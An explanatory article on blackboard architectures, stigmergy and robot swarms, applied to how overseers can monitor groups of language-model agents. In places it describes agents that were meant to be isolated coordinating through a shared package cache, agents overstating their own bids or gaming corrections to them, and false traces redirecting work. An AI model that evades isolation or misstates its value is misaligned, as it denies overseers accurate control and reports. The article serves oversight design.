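# Blackboard systems, stigmergy and robot swarms as guides to overseeing groups of AI agents

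## What blackboard systems, stigmergy and robot swarms are

Blackboard systems, stigmergy and swarm robotics are three ways for many independent parts to work on one task without giving each other instructions. A blackboard system is a computer program in which specialist modules build up a solution in a common database while a separate component chooses which module acts next. Stigmergy is coordination through traces, in which an agent's action changes its surroundings and the change prompts another action by the same agent or a different one. Swarm robotics is the engineering of large groups of fairly simple robots that act on local information, with no central controller. Blackboard systems came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1970s, and the idea of stigmergy came from a zoologist's study of termites in 1959. Swarm robotics drew on the insect work and was still a new field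 in 2005.

These older results matter again because programs built on large language models now work in groups that share code repositories, task boards, databases and memory files. Any store that several agents can both read and write is a shared workspace. Some shared workspaces connect agents that nobody meant to connect. In 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate coordinated through a shared package cache. The overseer of a group of agents is the person or program responsible for noticing and correcting what the group does. Overseers face problems that researchers studied for decades in blackboard systems and insects, including who acts next and how much an outsider can tell from what the members leave behind.

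### The blackboard model and Hearsay-II

Corkill, in *Blackboard Systems* (1991), explains the model by imagining human specialists sitting beside a large blackboard. Someone writes the problem on it. Each specialist watches the board and adds a contribution when it has enough information for her to do so, which may then allow another specialist to contribute. The specialists do not talk to one another. Several may want to write at once, so a separate manager decides whose turn it is.

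In software, the specialists are modules called knowledge sources, the board is a global database, and the manager is the control component. A knowledge source needs no information about the others, not even that they exist, so a developer can add, improve or remove one without changing the rest. One may be a set of rules and another a neural network. Each knowledge source supplies easily computed estimates of the value of its contribution and the resources it would require. The control component uses these estimates to choose among the knowledge sources because it lacks their expertise.

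Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, was the first blackboard system, according to Nii's *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (1986). Its predecessor at Carnegie-Mellon University, Hearsay-I, handled a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, according to Erman and Lesser's *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*. Hearsay-II handled connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words and interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

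Speech suited the design because errors at one stage spread to the next. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" and so has four candidate phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". A program that settles on one guess early will often be wrong, so Hearsay-II kept rival guesses side by side. Its blackboard had levels for acoustic measurements, sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences, whole phrases and, at the top, a database query. Each guess, or hypothesis, belonged to one level and had a label (the word "flying", say), start and end times within the utterance, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links connected it to the hypotheses that had suggested it.

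Every knowledge source, or module, had a condition and an action. One module posted syllable hypotheses, and a second posted words when a new syllable appeared, without either calling the other. When a change on the blackboard met a module's condition, its action joined a queue, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting action had the highest priority.

Erman and colleagues follow a 2.25-second spoken question through the program, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which a user might ask when searching a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. After the lower modules had divided the sound into segments and identified possible syllables, the word module posted 90 words. These included four of the question's six words ("are", "by", "and", "Feldman"); the other 86 were wrong. Another module combined neighboring words into four starting fragments: "are" at the start of the sentence,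 rated 97; "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90; "eight", rated 85; and "Shaw and Marvin", rated 75.

The program then tried to extend the fragments. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a check against the sound eliminated 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, the wrong word "Reddy" scored 85 and the right word "any" scored 65. Neither score was high enough to pursue at once, so the scheduler turned to other fragments. It soon dropped "eight". The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", and 24 passed the sound check, with "Feigenbaum" scoring highest. The search continued backward through the sentence. "By" scored slightly higher than "about", and the phrase-building module then placed "any" before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". It found that "any" was also the last word of "are any", a fragment the scheduler had set aside, and merged the two into a complete sentence, rated 85.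 Another module then deactivated several dozen competing hypotheses that could no longer win.

A strict left-to-right search that kept only the best word at each point would have gone wrong at the second word. Hearsay-II recovered because the weaker guess stayed on the blackboard until evidence from the end of the sentence supported it. Keeping intermediate guesses also makes a blackboard system comparatively easy to inspect, because the database contains the guesses, their ratings and the links between them.

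### Stigmergy

Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999) describes a puzzle about social insects called the coordination paradox. Each insect seems to work as if it were alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. One school, following the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, treated the colony as an organism with its own laws, which described the coordination but didn't explain it. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud took the opposite view, that collective work was only individual work done side by side. This came close to denying that there was any coordination to explain.

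Pierre-Paul Grassé, a French zoologist, coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 from the Greek *stigma*, a sting or sign, and *ergon*, work. He had watched termites rebuild a damaged nest. At first the workers drop pellets of soil more or less at random. The pellets contain a pheromone, a chemical signal, and once a deposit reaches a critical size it attracts termites to add more, so the heap grows into a pillar. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes how the pillars eventually meet in arches. No termite needs a plan, because each responds to what is already built.

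Heylighen, a theorist of complex systems, extended the idea well beyond insects, to website edits and even chemical reactions. Paredes García (2026), in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, a study of trading programs that react to one another's entries on a blockchain, boils Heylighen's account down to four components: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a stimulation rule that connects a trace to the next action. (Heylighen's own abstract for *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* (2015) divides the matter a little differently, into action, agent, medium, trace and coordination.)

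*Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) writes the loop in symbols. Let $m_t$ be the state of the medium at step $t$. When agent $j$ performs an action $a_j$, the medium changes to $m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_j)$, where $U$ is the medium's update rule. Agent $i$ observes $O_i(m_{t+1})$, the part of the new state it can access. An activation test $P_i$ gives 1 or 0 for that observation. If it gives 1, the agent responds with the action $R_i(O_i(m_{t+1}))$, which changes the medium again. A trace is any feature of the new state that can affect a later observation.

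This definition doesn't require a message or an intention. If one agent creates a directory and another can list directories, the directory's name is a trace, whatever the first agent intended. An overseer can therefore look for possible traces by checking which features of the store one agent has permission to change and another has permission to see, which is easier than working out the agents' motives. Parunak (2005), in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, considers the most important difference between agents and their environment to be that the agents' internal state is hidden, while the environment's state is open to anyone with suitable sensors. So an overseer who can read the medium may still have to guess the rules by which agents respond to it.

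Theraulaz and Bonabeau distinguish quantitative stigmergy, in which a stronger trace of the same kind makes a response more likely, from qualitative stigmergy, in which different kinds of trace set off different actions. Termite pillars are an example of quantitative stigmergy. An example they give of qualitative stigmergy is a solitary wasp, *Paralastor*, that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages. Each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. In a 1978 experiment, Smith made a round hole, which is the stimulus for stage one, in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a whole second funnel on top of the first. This is good evidence that the wasp works from the current state of the mud and not from memory. It also shows that anyone who can plant a false trace can redirect the work without touching the worker.

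Parunak adds a distinction between markers, which agents deposit as signals, and the work itself, whose present state can be signal enough. The technical name for coordination through the work itself is sematectonic stigmergy. Since the two distinctions are independent, they give four combinations, for which Parunak has these examples:

| | Marker | The work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Following the gradient of a single pheromone | Ants piling up corpses where corpses are already dense |
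| Qualitative | Decisions based on combinations of pheromones | Wasps adding a cell where the comb has a certain shape |

Real cases mix them. People wear a path across a lawn (work), and then the college paves it or puts up a sign (marker). Parunak remarks that the improved path is easier to follow but slower to disappear when people stop needing it. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, treats all such differences as matters of degree, including the number of agents. The lone wasp already coordinates with itself through the mud. A second wasp that came across the unfinished funnel could continue building it, because neither wasp's behavior depends on who did the earlier work. Similarly, if a program leaves progress notes for its own next session, any other program with access to the file should be able to join in.

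### Robot swarms

The phrase "swarm intelligence" began in the 1980s as a "buzz word", in the words of Şahin, Girgin and colleagues. The roboticist Gerardo Beni used it for a class of robotic systems made of many cells. Its meaning then shifted toward optimization algorithms and insect studies, and "swarm robotics" came into use for the branch with physical machines. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, describes that branch as a new way to coordinate large numbers of relatively simple robots, with social insects as the model. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2021), in *Swarm Robotics*, define it more fully as the design, construction and deployment of large groups of robots that cooperate on a problem or task. They say it draws on fish schools and bird flocks as well as insects.

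The founders hoped to give robot swarms three properties that biologists had seen in insect colonies. *A Review of Studies in Swarm Robotics* (Bayındır and Şahin, 2007) lists them as robustness, flexibility and scalability. A robust swarm keeps working when some members fail. A flexible swarm redistributes its members among tasks as conditions change. A scalable swarm still works when it becomes much larger. There is a definite reason to hope for scalability, because if each robot deals only with what is near it, its load does not grow with the group. Sixteen years after Şahin's paper, Dorigo and colleagues still state the three properties as an aim of the field.

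The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, whom Parunak quotes, were wary of collective behavior that no one had programmed into the individual agents. They compared it to chaos and advised builders of agent systems to keep the channels between agents few. Parunak would rather learn to design for good collective behavior, but concedes that the structures a group forms can harm its owners, as in herding. Overseers of language-model agents now face a similar disagreement over whether to close channels or learn to manage them.

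### Telling them apart

A blackboard system is a way to organize a program, stigmergy is a mechanism, and a swarm is a kind of group, so one thing can fall under two of the names. An ant colony is a swarm that uses stigmergy. A flock of birds is a swarm that mostly does not use stigmergy. Heylighen notes in *Stigmergy* that each bird adjusts directly to its neighbors in real time, whereas a trace can affect an agent that was not there when another agent left it. Hearsay-II also meets the definition of stigmergy, since its modules respond to changes that other modules make in a common medium, but it has a scheduler as well.

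For Corkill, a true blackboard system needs closely interacting knowledge sources and a separate control mechanism that picks the next step based on what is on the board. People sometimes use the name for any program whose parts communicate through a global database. Corkill's extreme example is a set of Fortran routines that use COMMON, a block of memory open to all of them. Such routines normally run in an order that the programmer fixed beforehand. For oversight, it also matters whether anyone designed the medium for coordination. Corkill's criterion and this question together settle most of the doubtful cases.

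A tuple space is one of these. David Gelernter introduced it in 1985 with the programming language Linda. Processes put small records, called tuples, into a common memory, and other processes read or remove them by describing the contents they want. The process that writes a tuple need not know which process will take it, or when. Gelernter designed the tuple space for coordination, but it has no component that ranks the possible next steps and chooses one, so it is not a blackboard system on its own. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Terrarium* (2025), a proposal for studying the security of groups of language-model agents, counts tuple spaces, append-only event logs, shared documents and searchable memories as present-day forms of the blackboard. This is a reasonable description of the board, but it is misleading about the whole system because it leaves out the component that chooses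 the next step.

A message queue holds messages until a receiving program collects them. It also serves to connect programs and lacks a control component in Corkill's sense. It may deliver messages in order of arrival or by a priority label, but not according to what they would contribute to the solution. It is a poor medium for stigmergy because collecting a message usually removes it and leaves no lasting trace. An event log is better because it keeps its entries.

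A code repository is an intermediate case. Its designers meant it to store successive versions of a program and let people combine their changes, so it is partly for coordination, but not for the minute-by-minute coordination of automatic agents. It does not choose who works next. A package cache is designed for efficiency rather than coordination. It keeps local copies of software packages so that machines need not download them again. If agents can add entries or names that other agents can see, the cache becomes an incidental channel, a shared workspace that no one intended for communication.

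The answers affect what an overseer can do. If a system has a control component, every action passes through it, and an overseer can record, delay or refuse each action there. In a tuple space or a repository, the overseer has only the store to work with. In a package cache, the overseer may not know there is anything to look at.

### Language-model agents and their workspaces

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, over many steps. By 2026 developers were running such agents in groups and giving them every kind of workspace described above. A few of the resulting systems are blackboard systems by Corkill's standard. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a design in which agents communicate only through the blackboard and have no private memory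 module. A control unit, also a language model, reads the question, the current messages and a description of each agent's abilities, then selects which agents act in the next round. One agent criticizes what the others have posted, and another looks for contradictions. The main difference from Corkill's model is that the control unit uses the descriptions to judge what each agent could contribute, instead of having the agents submit their own estimates.

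Task boards are simpler. Each task has a status, which Paredes García writes as OPEN, CLAIMED or DONE, and an agent that sees an open task it can do claims it. The status is a qualitative marker, and no one assigns the work. The weakness is that several agents may see a task as OPEN at the same moment, and all but one of them then waste their effort.

Coordination of this kind can also appear in a workspace without anyone planning it. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026), published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a week in which the consultancy Thoughtworks put ten engineers in a room in Barcelona to build a system for airlines to use when flights go wrong. The engineers worked with many coding agents in a single repository and finished in four days. They had told the agents to write plans tied to numbered sections of a common specification, and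 to store the plans in the repository. Later, because builds kept breaking, they told the agents to commit their changes continually and keep up with everyone else's. This rule was meant to catch faults early, but it also meant that each agent received the others' plans, with up-to-date progress marks.

The agents began to use them. One agent was writing the component that checks whether a recovery plan is valid, and another was writing the search that depends on that check. When one agent marked a line of a work plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the line was done, the other found notes on how the work had turned out and went ahead. The engineers noticed and started to rely on this. They told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that someone else was building and to integrate it when it arrived.

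Edwards-Alexander calls the repository a blackboard and the tuple space a more formal version of one, but grants that important parts of a blackboard were missing. By Corkill's test the missing part is the control component, and stigmergy is the more exact name because the progress marks were markers and the committed code was work that itself served as a signal. The report is one team's recollection, with no comparison run, and Edwards-Alexander doubts that the team could reliably reproduce the behavior, even after tracing it to a single prompt. A later change, which came close to an experiment, weakened the coordination. The constant commits had overloaded the automatic build system, so the engineers had the agents push only larger, coherent pieces of work, and the agents stopped getting steady updates about one another. An earlier change to how often files moved had started the coordination,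 and the engineers made both changes while trying to fix the builds.

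## How blackboard systems decide which agent acts next

The control component of a blackboard system has to rank the modules' possible contributions before they are made, without having the modules' expertise. Between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, researchers developed it from a scheduler that rated single actions into programs that planned and recorded their own strategy. Each addition made better use of the available computing time but gave developers more to build.

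### One turn of the control cycle

A cycle starts with an event, which is any addition, change or removal on the blackboard. Corkill explains that each knowledge source registers the kinds of event relevant to it, rather than scanning the board for them, and the system then considers only the knowledge sources registered for that kind of event. If the event meets a knowledge source's condition, it triggers that knowledge source and creates a pending action, which pairs the knowledge source with the data that triggered it. One knowledge source can have several pending actions at once, so the control component sometimes chooses between two uses of the same expertise.

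Each triggered module then submits an estimate of how valuable its contribution would be and how much work it would take. The module calculates this with a fast approximation written by its programmer, so it doesn't have to do the work first. The list of pending actions with their ratings is called the agenda. The control component runs the action at the top, holds any new events until that action finishes, and starts again. This is opportunistic control, in which the system always takes the action that best suits the current state of the board instead of following an order fixed in advance.

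Suppose a blackboard program is looking for the cause of a website's slowdown, and one module has just posted the hypothesis that the database is slow. This triggers three other modules. The program gives each module's action the priority $P = wq - c$, where $q$ is the module's own estimate of the quality of its contribution, from 0 to 100, $w$ is a weight from 0 to 1 that the control component assigns to that part of the problem, and $c$ is the module's estimate of how many seconds the action will take. The formula and numbers are invented for illustration.

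| Pending action | Quality $q$ | Weight $w$ | Cost $c$ | Priority $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database's query log | 60 | 1.0 | 10 | 50 |
| Check the network | 80 | 0.5 | 5 | 35 |
| Run a load test on the database | 90 | 1.0 | 60 | 30 |

The program reads the log first. Ten seconds later the log module posts a new hypothesis, that a backup job is locking the tables. This triggers a fourth action, pausing the backup and measuring again, which has $q = 90$, $w = 1$ and $c = 20$, so its priority is 70. A load test would now add little, so its quality estimate drops to 40 and its priority to −20. The control component cuts the weight of the network check to 0.2, which lowers its priority to 11. The new action therefore runs next, ahead of the two that were already waiting.

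The running order in this example is sensitive to the estimates. If the load test's programmer had guessed 30 seconds instead of 60, the test's priority would have been 60 and it would have run first.

### Focus of attention in Hearsay-II

Each triggered module gave Hearsay-II's scheduler the hypotheses that had triggered it and a stylized description of the changes it would probably make. According to Erman and colleagues, the scheduler combined these with information about the whole board, such as how credible the best hypotheses were at each level and in each stretch of the sentence. It also tracked how much processing had taken place since those hypotheses appeared. A leading hypothesis that did not soon become part of a larger one lost some priority. When several rivals had similar ratings, the scheduler selected the actions to extend them at around the same time, so the search automatically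 became broader where the evidence was ambiguous.

Two experiments measured the benefit of this scheduling. The first compared the scheduler with a version that ran every triggered action in no particular order. With the scheduler, the program failed to recognize 29 percent of the test sentences word for word, compared with 48 percent without ordering, and it used less than half as much processing time. In the second, a search that started from the most promising fragments anywhere in the sentence had an error rate of 33 percent, compared with 53 percent for a search from left to right. These are large gains, but they come from intermediate versions of one program tested on small sets of sentences.

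Opportunistic control failed, however, where the ratings were poor. Early versions of Hearsay-II also used it for sounds, syllables and single words, where the designers found it "ineffective and harmful". The word module proposed only about 75 percent of the words the speaker had said. The correct words it did propose ranked between fourth and fifth on average, among about 20 wrong words competing for the same stretch of sound. The designers went back to processing the lower levels completely, one after another, and kept opportunistic control for word sequences, whose ratings were more reliable. Starting from single words anywhere in the sentence also proved worse than going from left to right.

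The scheduler could not rule out that a longer search would find a better answer, so a separate module had to decide when to stop. HWIM, a rival speech system from the company BBN, had one strategy that guaranteed the first complete sentence it found was the best it would ever find. This was possible because information about HWIM's particular modules was built into its scheduler, which made modules harder to add or replace.

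### Events, goals and recorded strategies

HASP, a 1970s program that interpreted sonar signals, chose among events rather than actions. Its control component first decided which change on the board to deal with, and the type of change then determined which modules ran. Event-based control needs fewer ratings than Hearsay-II's scheduler, but it is coarser because someone has to decide beforehand which types of event matter most. AGE, a general toolkit that Nii and others developed at Stanford from 1977 for building blackboard systems, also ranked events.

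Both methods respond to what has just happened. Durfee and Lesser object in *Incremental Planning to Control a Blackboard-Based Problem Solver* that a purely data-directed program can judge an action only by its expected immediate result. Victor Lesser, one of Hearsay-II's designers, worked with Corkill at the University of Massachusetts on a simulated network that tracked vehicles from the sounds they made. Each node of this network, the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, was a blackboard system with a second board for goals, such as extending a vehicle's track to the next moment. An action's rating depended both on how credible its result would probably be and on the ratings of the goals it would serve. An important goal could raise the ratings of its subgoals, so an unpromising action could move up the agenda because something valuable depended on it.

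Durfee and Lesser then added a planner. It grouped the hypotheses on the board into a rough overview, which in their example showed four possible vehicle tracks. All four passed through the same region at the third moment and the same region at the fourth, so the planner could start with those two regions and put off choosing among the tracks. Where the tracks diverged, it favored steps that took little computation and those that would best distinguish the tracks. It made detailed plans only for the next intermediate goal, compared each result with its prediction, and repaired or dropped the plan if they differed. This monitoring and adjusting of a control strategy while the system runs is called meta-level control.

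The overview took little computation because it ignored many constraints, and three of the four tracks in the example were impossible. The planner also needed a rough model of the resources each module used and the outputs it produced. Corkill's control component doesn't need such models because the modules supply their own estimates. Planning therefore reduced the independence that had made modules easy to exchange.

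Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1, a system from Stanford, uses a separate blackboard for the control problem. Some knowledge sources work on the task, while others post control decisions, such as which part of the problem to concentrate on for now. The scheduler rates pending actions by how well they fit the decisions in force. Because these decisions stay on the board, a person can find out which strategy the program was following when it chose an action. In Hearsay-II, a formula inside the scheduler set the priorities, so anyone who wanted to know the strategy had to work it out from the order of the actions.

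Reasoning about control takes time away from the task. *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, reports on a 1987 meeting in Seattle where Alan Garvey presented experiments with PROTEAN, an application built on BB1. According to the report, the experiments showed conclusively that the benefits of control reasoning outweighed its overhead. The report gives no figures, and the experiments covered only one application, so they do not settle how much control reasoning is worthwhile in other programs.

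### Organizational structuring

All these schedulers rely on the whole agenda being visible in one place. Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, considered networks where this is impossible because communication is too limited for any node to know what all the others are doing. A single controller would also bring down the network if it failed.

Lack of coordination had caused problems in a version of Hearsay-II spread over three nodes, each of which chose its own work and sent its best hypotheses to the others. Sometimes a node found a good solution for its part of the sentence but kept producing worse alternatives because it had no way to turn to something else. In other cases a node's data was so noisy that it could not reach the right answer alone. It often reached a wrong one quickly, and its message then distracted nodes working with better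 data.

Their remedy is organizational structuring, in which the network keeps a general plan of responsibilities and each node works out for itself what to do within it. In the vehicle testbed, each node stores the plan in a data structure called the organizational blackboard. It records how important it is for the node to produce certain kinds of hypotheses for certain areas and times, and which nodes it should exchange hypotheses and goals with. Another setting determines how much weight the node gives these responsibilities compared with requests from other nodes and goals that arise from its own work. A node can therefore depart from the plan when its local evidence is strong.

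The plan contains only decisions that concern many nodes and do not quickly go out of date. The nodes must cover every part of the problem and interact so that their results fit together, all within the available computing power and communication. Corkill and Lesser aimed for acceptable performance rather than the best assignment of work, because they believed that even in a small network the effort of calculating the best assignment would far outweigh the benefit. They also wanted the network to detect when its structure no longer suited the problem and to compare the drawbacks of reorganizing with those of carrying on, and they planned a component for diagnosing faults automatically. In 1984 the testbed was running, but having the network reorganize itself was still a goal.

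Such a plan is useful to an overseer because it is short and changes slowly, and because editing it can change what a node works on. But it does not show which action a node will take next, and nodes are allowed to deviate from it.

### Why few blackboard systems reached daily use

In 1991 Corkill asked why there were still so few blackboard applications. Lee Erman, another of Hearsay-II's designers, had suggested two reasons in 1989. The first was that the advantages appear only in complex problems, and blackboard systems had not been outside research laboratories long enough for many such projects to be finished. The second was that a blackboard helps developers find out how to solve a problem, but once they know, they can often rebuild the program without the blackboard or the scheduler. Corkill agreed that this had happened in some projects.

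HARPY, another speech program from Carnegie-Mellon, shows how much a program can do without opportunistic control. It used the same vocabulary and grammar as Hearsay-II, but its developers compiled nearly all its knowledge beforehand into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computing. A fairly simple left-to-right search then matched each spoken sentence against the network. However, new kinds of knowledge were hard to add, and the network grew very large as the language became more complex.

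Corkill's reasons were more practical. There was no commercial software for building blackboard systems, few developers had experience with them, and people believed they ran slowly and were hard to build. Early teams had to write the board, the scheduler and the retrieval code themselves, often in a hurry, and the shortcuts they took made some systems slow. At the 1987 workshop, critics' complaints ranged from blackboards being too slow for urgent tasks to being too slow for anything, and the participants had no agreed measure of performance to use in response. Corkill was a founder of a company that sold blackboard software, which may have influenced his view that these obstacles were disappearing.

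Some blackboard systems did reach regular use. Corkill describes one, begun in 1985, that diagnosed the state of a phosphorus furnace and recommended settings to the operators. Its owner, the chemical company FMC, called the savings significant but did not publish them, and planned to extend the system to three more furnaces. *The OPUS Pipeline* (Rose, 1996) describes software for processing Hubble Space Telescope data as a "fully concurrent blackboard". Rose says that tightly coupled systems from the mainframe era had handled changing requirements poorly.

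Erman's second reason applies to language-model agents too. If a team already knows the right sequence of steps, a fixed sequence takes fewer resources to run and is easier to check than a scheduler. The case for a blackboard is strongest when nobody can write down the sequence beforehand.

### Language models in the scheduler's place

Three recent systems use a blackboard for such problems, and each replaces a different part of the classical control cycle. The models they use are now well behind the best available, so the differences between the designs are more informative than the scores.

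*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* describes LbMAS, a system in which a language model serves as the control unit and alone chooses which agents act next. It can choose several agents per round, for up to four rounds. Bochen Han and Songmao Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with agents that ran on either Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. LbMAS averaged 81.7 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the best rival group of agents and 80.1 percent for Qwen reasoning step by step on its own. On MATH, a set of competition problems, LbMAS scored 72.8 percent with agents running on both models, lower than the 76.4 percent for Qwen alone. It scored 78.6 percent when all its agents ran on Qwen.

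In another test, which is more useful for judging the scheduler, Han and Zhang removed the control unit and told the agents to decide for themselves whether to respond to the board.

| Test set | Accuracy with control unit | Accuracy without | Tokens with control unit | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2% | 85.5% | 5.1 million | 18.8 million |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.0% | 53.5% | 3.0 million | 13.3 million |
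| MATH | 72.6% | 72.8% | 4.7 million | 13.9 million |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. The differences in accuracy are only one to four questions on each set, too few to be meaningful. So the control unit cut the cost by a factor of three to four and a half without measurably changing accuracy. In Hearsay-II, ordering the actions improved both cost and accuracy. A plausible explanation is that Hearsay-II's extra actions filled the board with wrong hypotheses, while most of the extra messages in LbMAS were just redundant. Still, removing useless messages seemed to help LbMAS, since accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points when the agent responsible for removing them only marked them.

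Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, use a mathematical scheduler to coordinate language-model agents that solve programming-contest problems. Their blackboard has four parts: a structured statement of the problem, competing strategies, tests with known failures, and possible repairs. Different agents propose strategies, write code, create tests, score the code and repair it. The scheduler is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly decides which branch to work on. It gives a branch $u$ that grows out of the point $v$ the score

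$$\bar{X}(u) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(v)+1)}{N(u)}}$$

where $\bar{X}(u)$ is the average reward the branch has earned, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favors branches it has seldom tried. Rewards depend 60 percent on correctness, mainly on whether the code passes tests, and 20 percent each on efficiency and code quality. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one branch has averaged 0.6 over 20 visits and another 0.4 over two, and that $C = 1$ and $N(v) = 22$. The scores are about 1.00 and 1.65, so the search will probably go to the weaker branch, because two visits are too few to rule it out. (It picks at random, with better odds for higher scores.)

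With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, ARIADNE solved 41.3 percent of the problems from the APPS collection at the first attempt. CodeSim, an earlier group of agents with a fixed plan, solved 18.0 percent. Wei and colleagues also ran their agents and blackboard with simpler schedulers. With a greedy scheduler, which always takes the action that looks best at the moment and never goes back, the agents solved 34.7 percent. The tree search therefore accounted for less than half of ARIADNE's advantage over CodeSim on APPS. It accounted for most of the advantage on LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer problems, where ARIADNE solved 20.9 percent with the tree search and 14.6 percent with the greedy scheduler, compared with 11.8 percent for CodeSim. ARIADNE used about two and a half times as many tokens as CodeSim on APPS, but only 11 percent more for each problem it solved.

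*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes the third system, in which agents volunteer. A main agent has to answer a question from a large collection of files without being told which files are relevant. Each of its helpers has studied one cluster of files, except for one that can search the web. The main agent posts a request on the blackboard without addressing anyone, and any helper that can contribute replies. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied. By Corkill's test, the system lacks a true control component because nothing ranks the offers before the helpers do the work. The main agent decides afterward which replies to use.

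Salemi and colleagues compared this with a version in which the main agent assigned work to helpers by name. Volunteering raised the average score across three benchmarks from 24.0 to 28.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 27.6 to 31.4 percent with Claude 4 Opus. On astronomy questions, which had the largest collection at 1,556 files, the score with Gemini rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent. They think volunteering helped because an agent that assigns work needs an accurate picture of what every helper knows, and it can't have one in a large collection. But assigned helpers were more accurate at identifying the right files for legal and wildfire questions. Volunteering also cost 1.8 times as much per question, just as LbMAS cost more without its control unit.

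### Bids that cannot be taken at face value

A classical knowledge source could misjudge its own value, but it could not exaggerate, because a programmer had fixed the procedure that produced the estimate. An agent that writes its own bid can misjudge its value in new ways for every task. It may also overstate that value if its training has rewarded winning assignments or appearing useful. None of the three papers tests agents that deliberately misstate their value. The closest evidence is the token count of LbMAS without its control unit, which suggests that agents that choose for themselves when to act volunteer far more often than the results justify.

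Experience with Hearsay-II's lower levels suggests that ranking by bad estimates can be worse than not ranking at all. Developers have two main alternatives to trusting the bids. One is to correct them using the agent's record, as HWIM did by calibrating each module's ratings against its performance on test data. In the website example, if the load test had previously taken twice its estimated time, the scheduler would double the next estimate. This works for consistent errors, but an agent that can learn how the correction works may adjust its bids to compensate.

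The other alternative is to give results more weight than bids. ARIADNE's strategy agent estimates how likely each of its proposals is to succeed, and these estimates influence the early search, but test results then raise or lower the value of each branch. This approach needs trustworthy tests, and in ARIADNE another agent writes some of them, so weak tests could give faulty code a high rating. Wei and colleagues also prevent the agents from changing the structured statement of the problem once the search has begun, to keep it from drifting, but an early misreading then stays in place for every agent.

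LbMAS doesn't use bids, because its control unit chooses agents from their descriptions. The control unit returns a list of names without ratings, so an overseer can see which agents it chose but not how close the others came or which estimate decided the choice. If the control unit also posted ratings and reasons on the board, as BB1's control modules posted their decisions, the overseer could compare them with later results, although a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Even an accurate rating measures only how much an action would help with the task, so access rules and merge gates are still needed to determine whether the agent may take it.

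### More than one action at a time

Corkill's cycle runs one action to completion before ranking the rest again. With agents that may work for minutes or hours on one step, this would leave most of the group idle. But if several actions run at once, each starts with a rating that the others' results may soon make obsolete. In the website example, if the log reader and the load test had started together, the log reader's result would have made the load test almost worthless after ten seconds, and the test would have run for another 50 seconds unless something stopped it.

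LbMAS limits the problem by working in rounds. The control unit chooses a group of agents, each adds its message in turn, and then the control unit reads the board again, so its choices are at most one round out of date. In the data-discovery system, the helpers work in parallel but write their replies on a separate board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues did this to keep the helpers from influencing one another. It protects them from the kind of distraction seen in the three-node version of Hearsay-II, where one node's hasty wrong answer misled others, but it also prevents them from building on one another's findings the way Hearsay-II's modules did. The parallel work did not save time in their tests either, since all the designs they timed took between 132 and 145 seconds per question.

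Of the classical methods, organizational structuring best suits larger groups that run continuously, because it doesn't require ranking individual actions centrally. When agents' responsibilities overlap little, one agent's result is less likely to undo the value of another's work. But this method removes the checkpoint that a control component gives the overseer, who has to rely instead on the plan of responsibilities and on what the agents leave in the shared workspace.

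## Recording and diagnosing a blackboard system's behavior

The modules of a blackboard system communicate only through the board, so anyone who can read the board sees every result that passes between them. Each entry also has a type. In the vehicle-tracking testbed, an entry described a signal, a group of related signals, a vehicle or a pattern of vehicles, either at one location or along a track through several, which made eight levels. Each entry also had a position, a time and a degree of belief, so an overseer could pick out the strongly believed vehicle tracks in one region and trace each one back to the sounds it was based on.

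If a scheduler runs one action at a time, the entries also have a definite order. But the board shows only the present state, so when a module changes a rating, the old value is lost unless the system keeps a history. An overseer often needs the old value to work out why something happened.

### A testbed with a hidden answer key

In *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*, Lesser and Corkill (1983) describe a tool for experimentally comparing designs for networks of problem-solving nodes. Their earlier trials with three copies of Hearsay-II had been slow to run, and its modules were too interdependent to rearrange easily. Vehicle tracking was easier to adjust. The experimenters could make the task harder by adding vehicles, making them sound more alike, or putting more errors into the sensor data. They could also change each node's modules and their accuracy, the connections between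 nodes, each node's responsibilities, and which nodes had authority over others.

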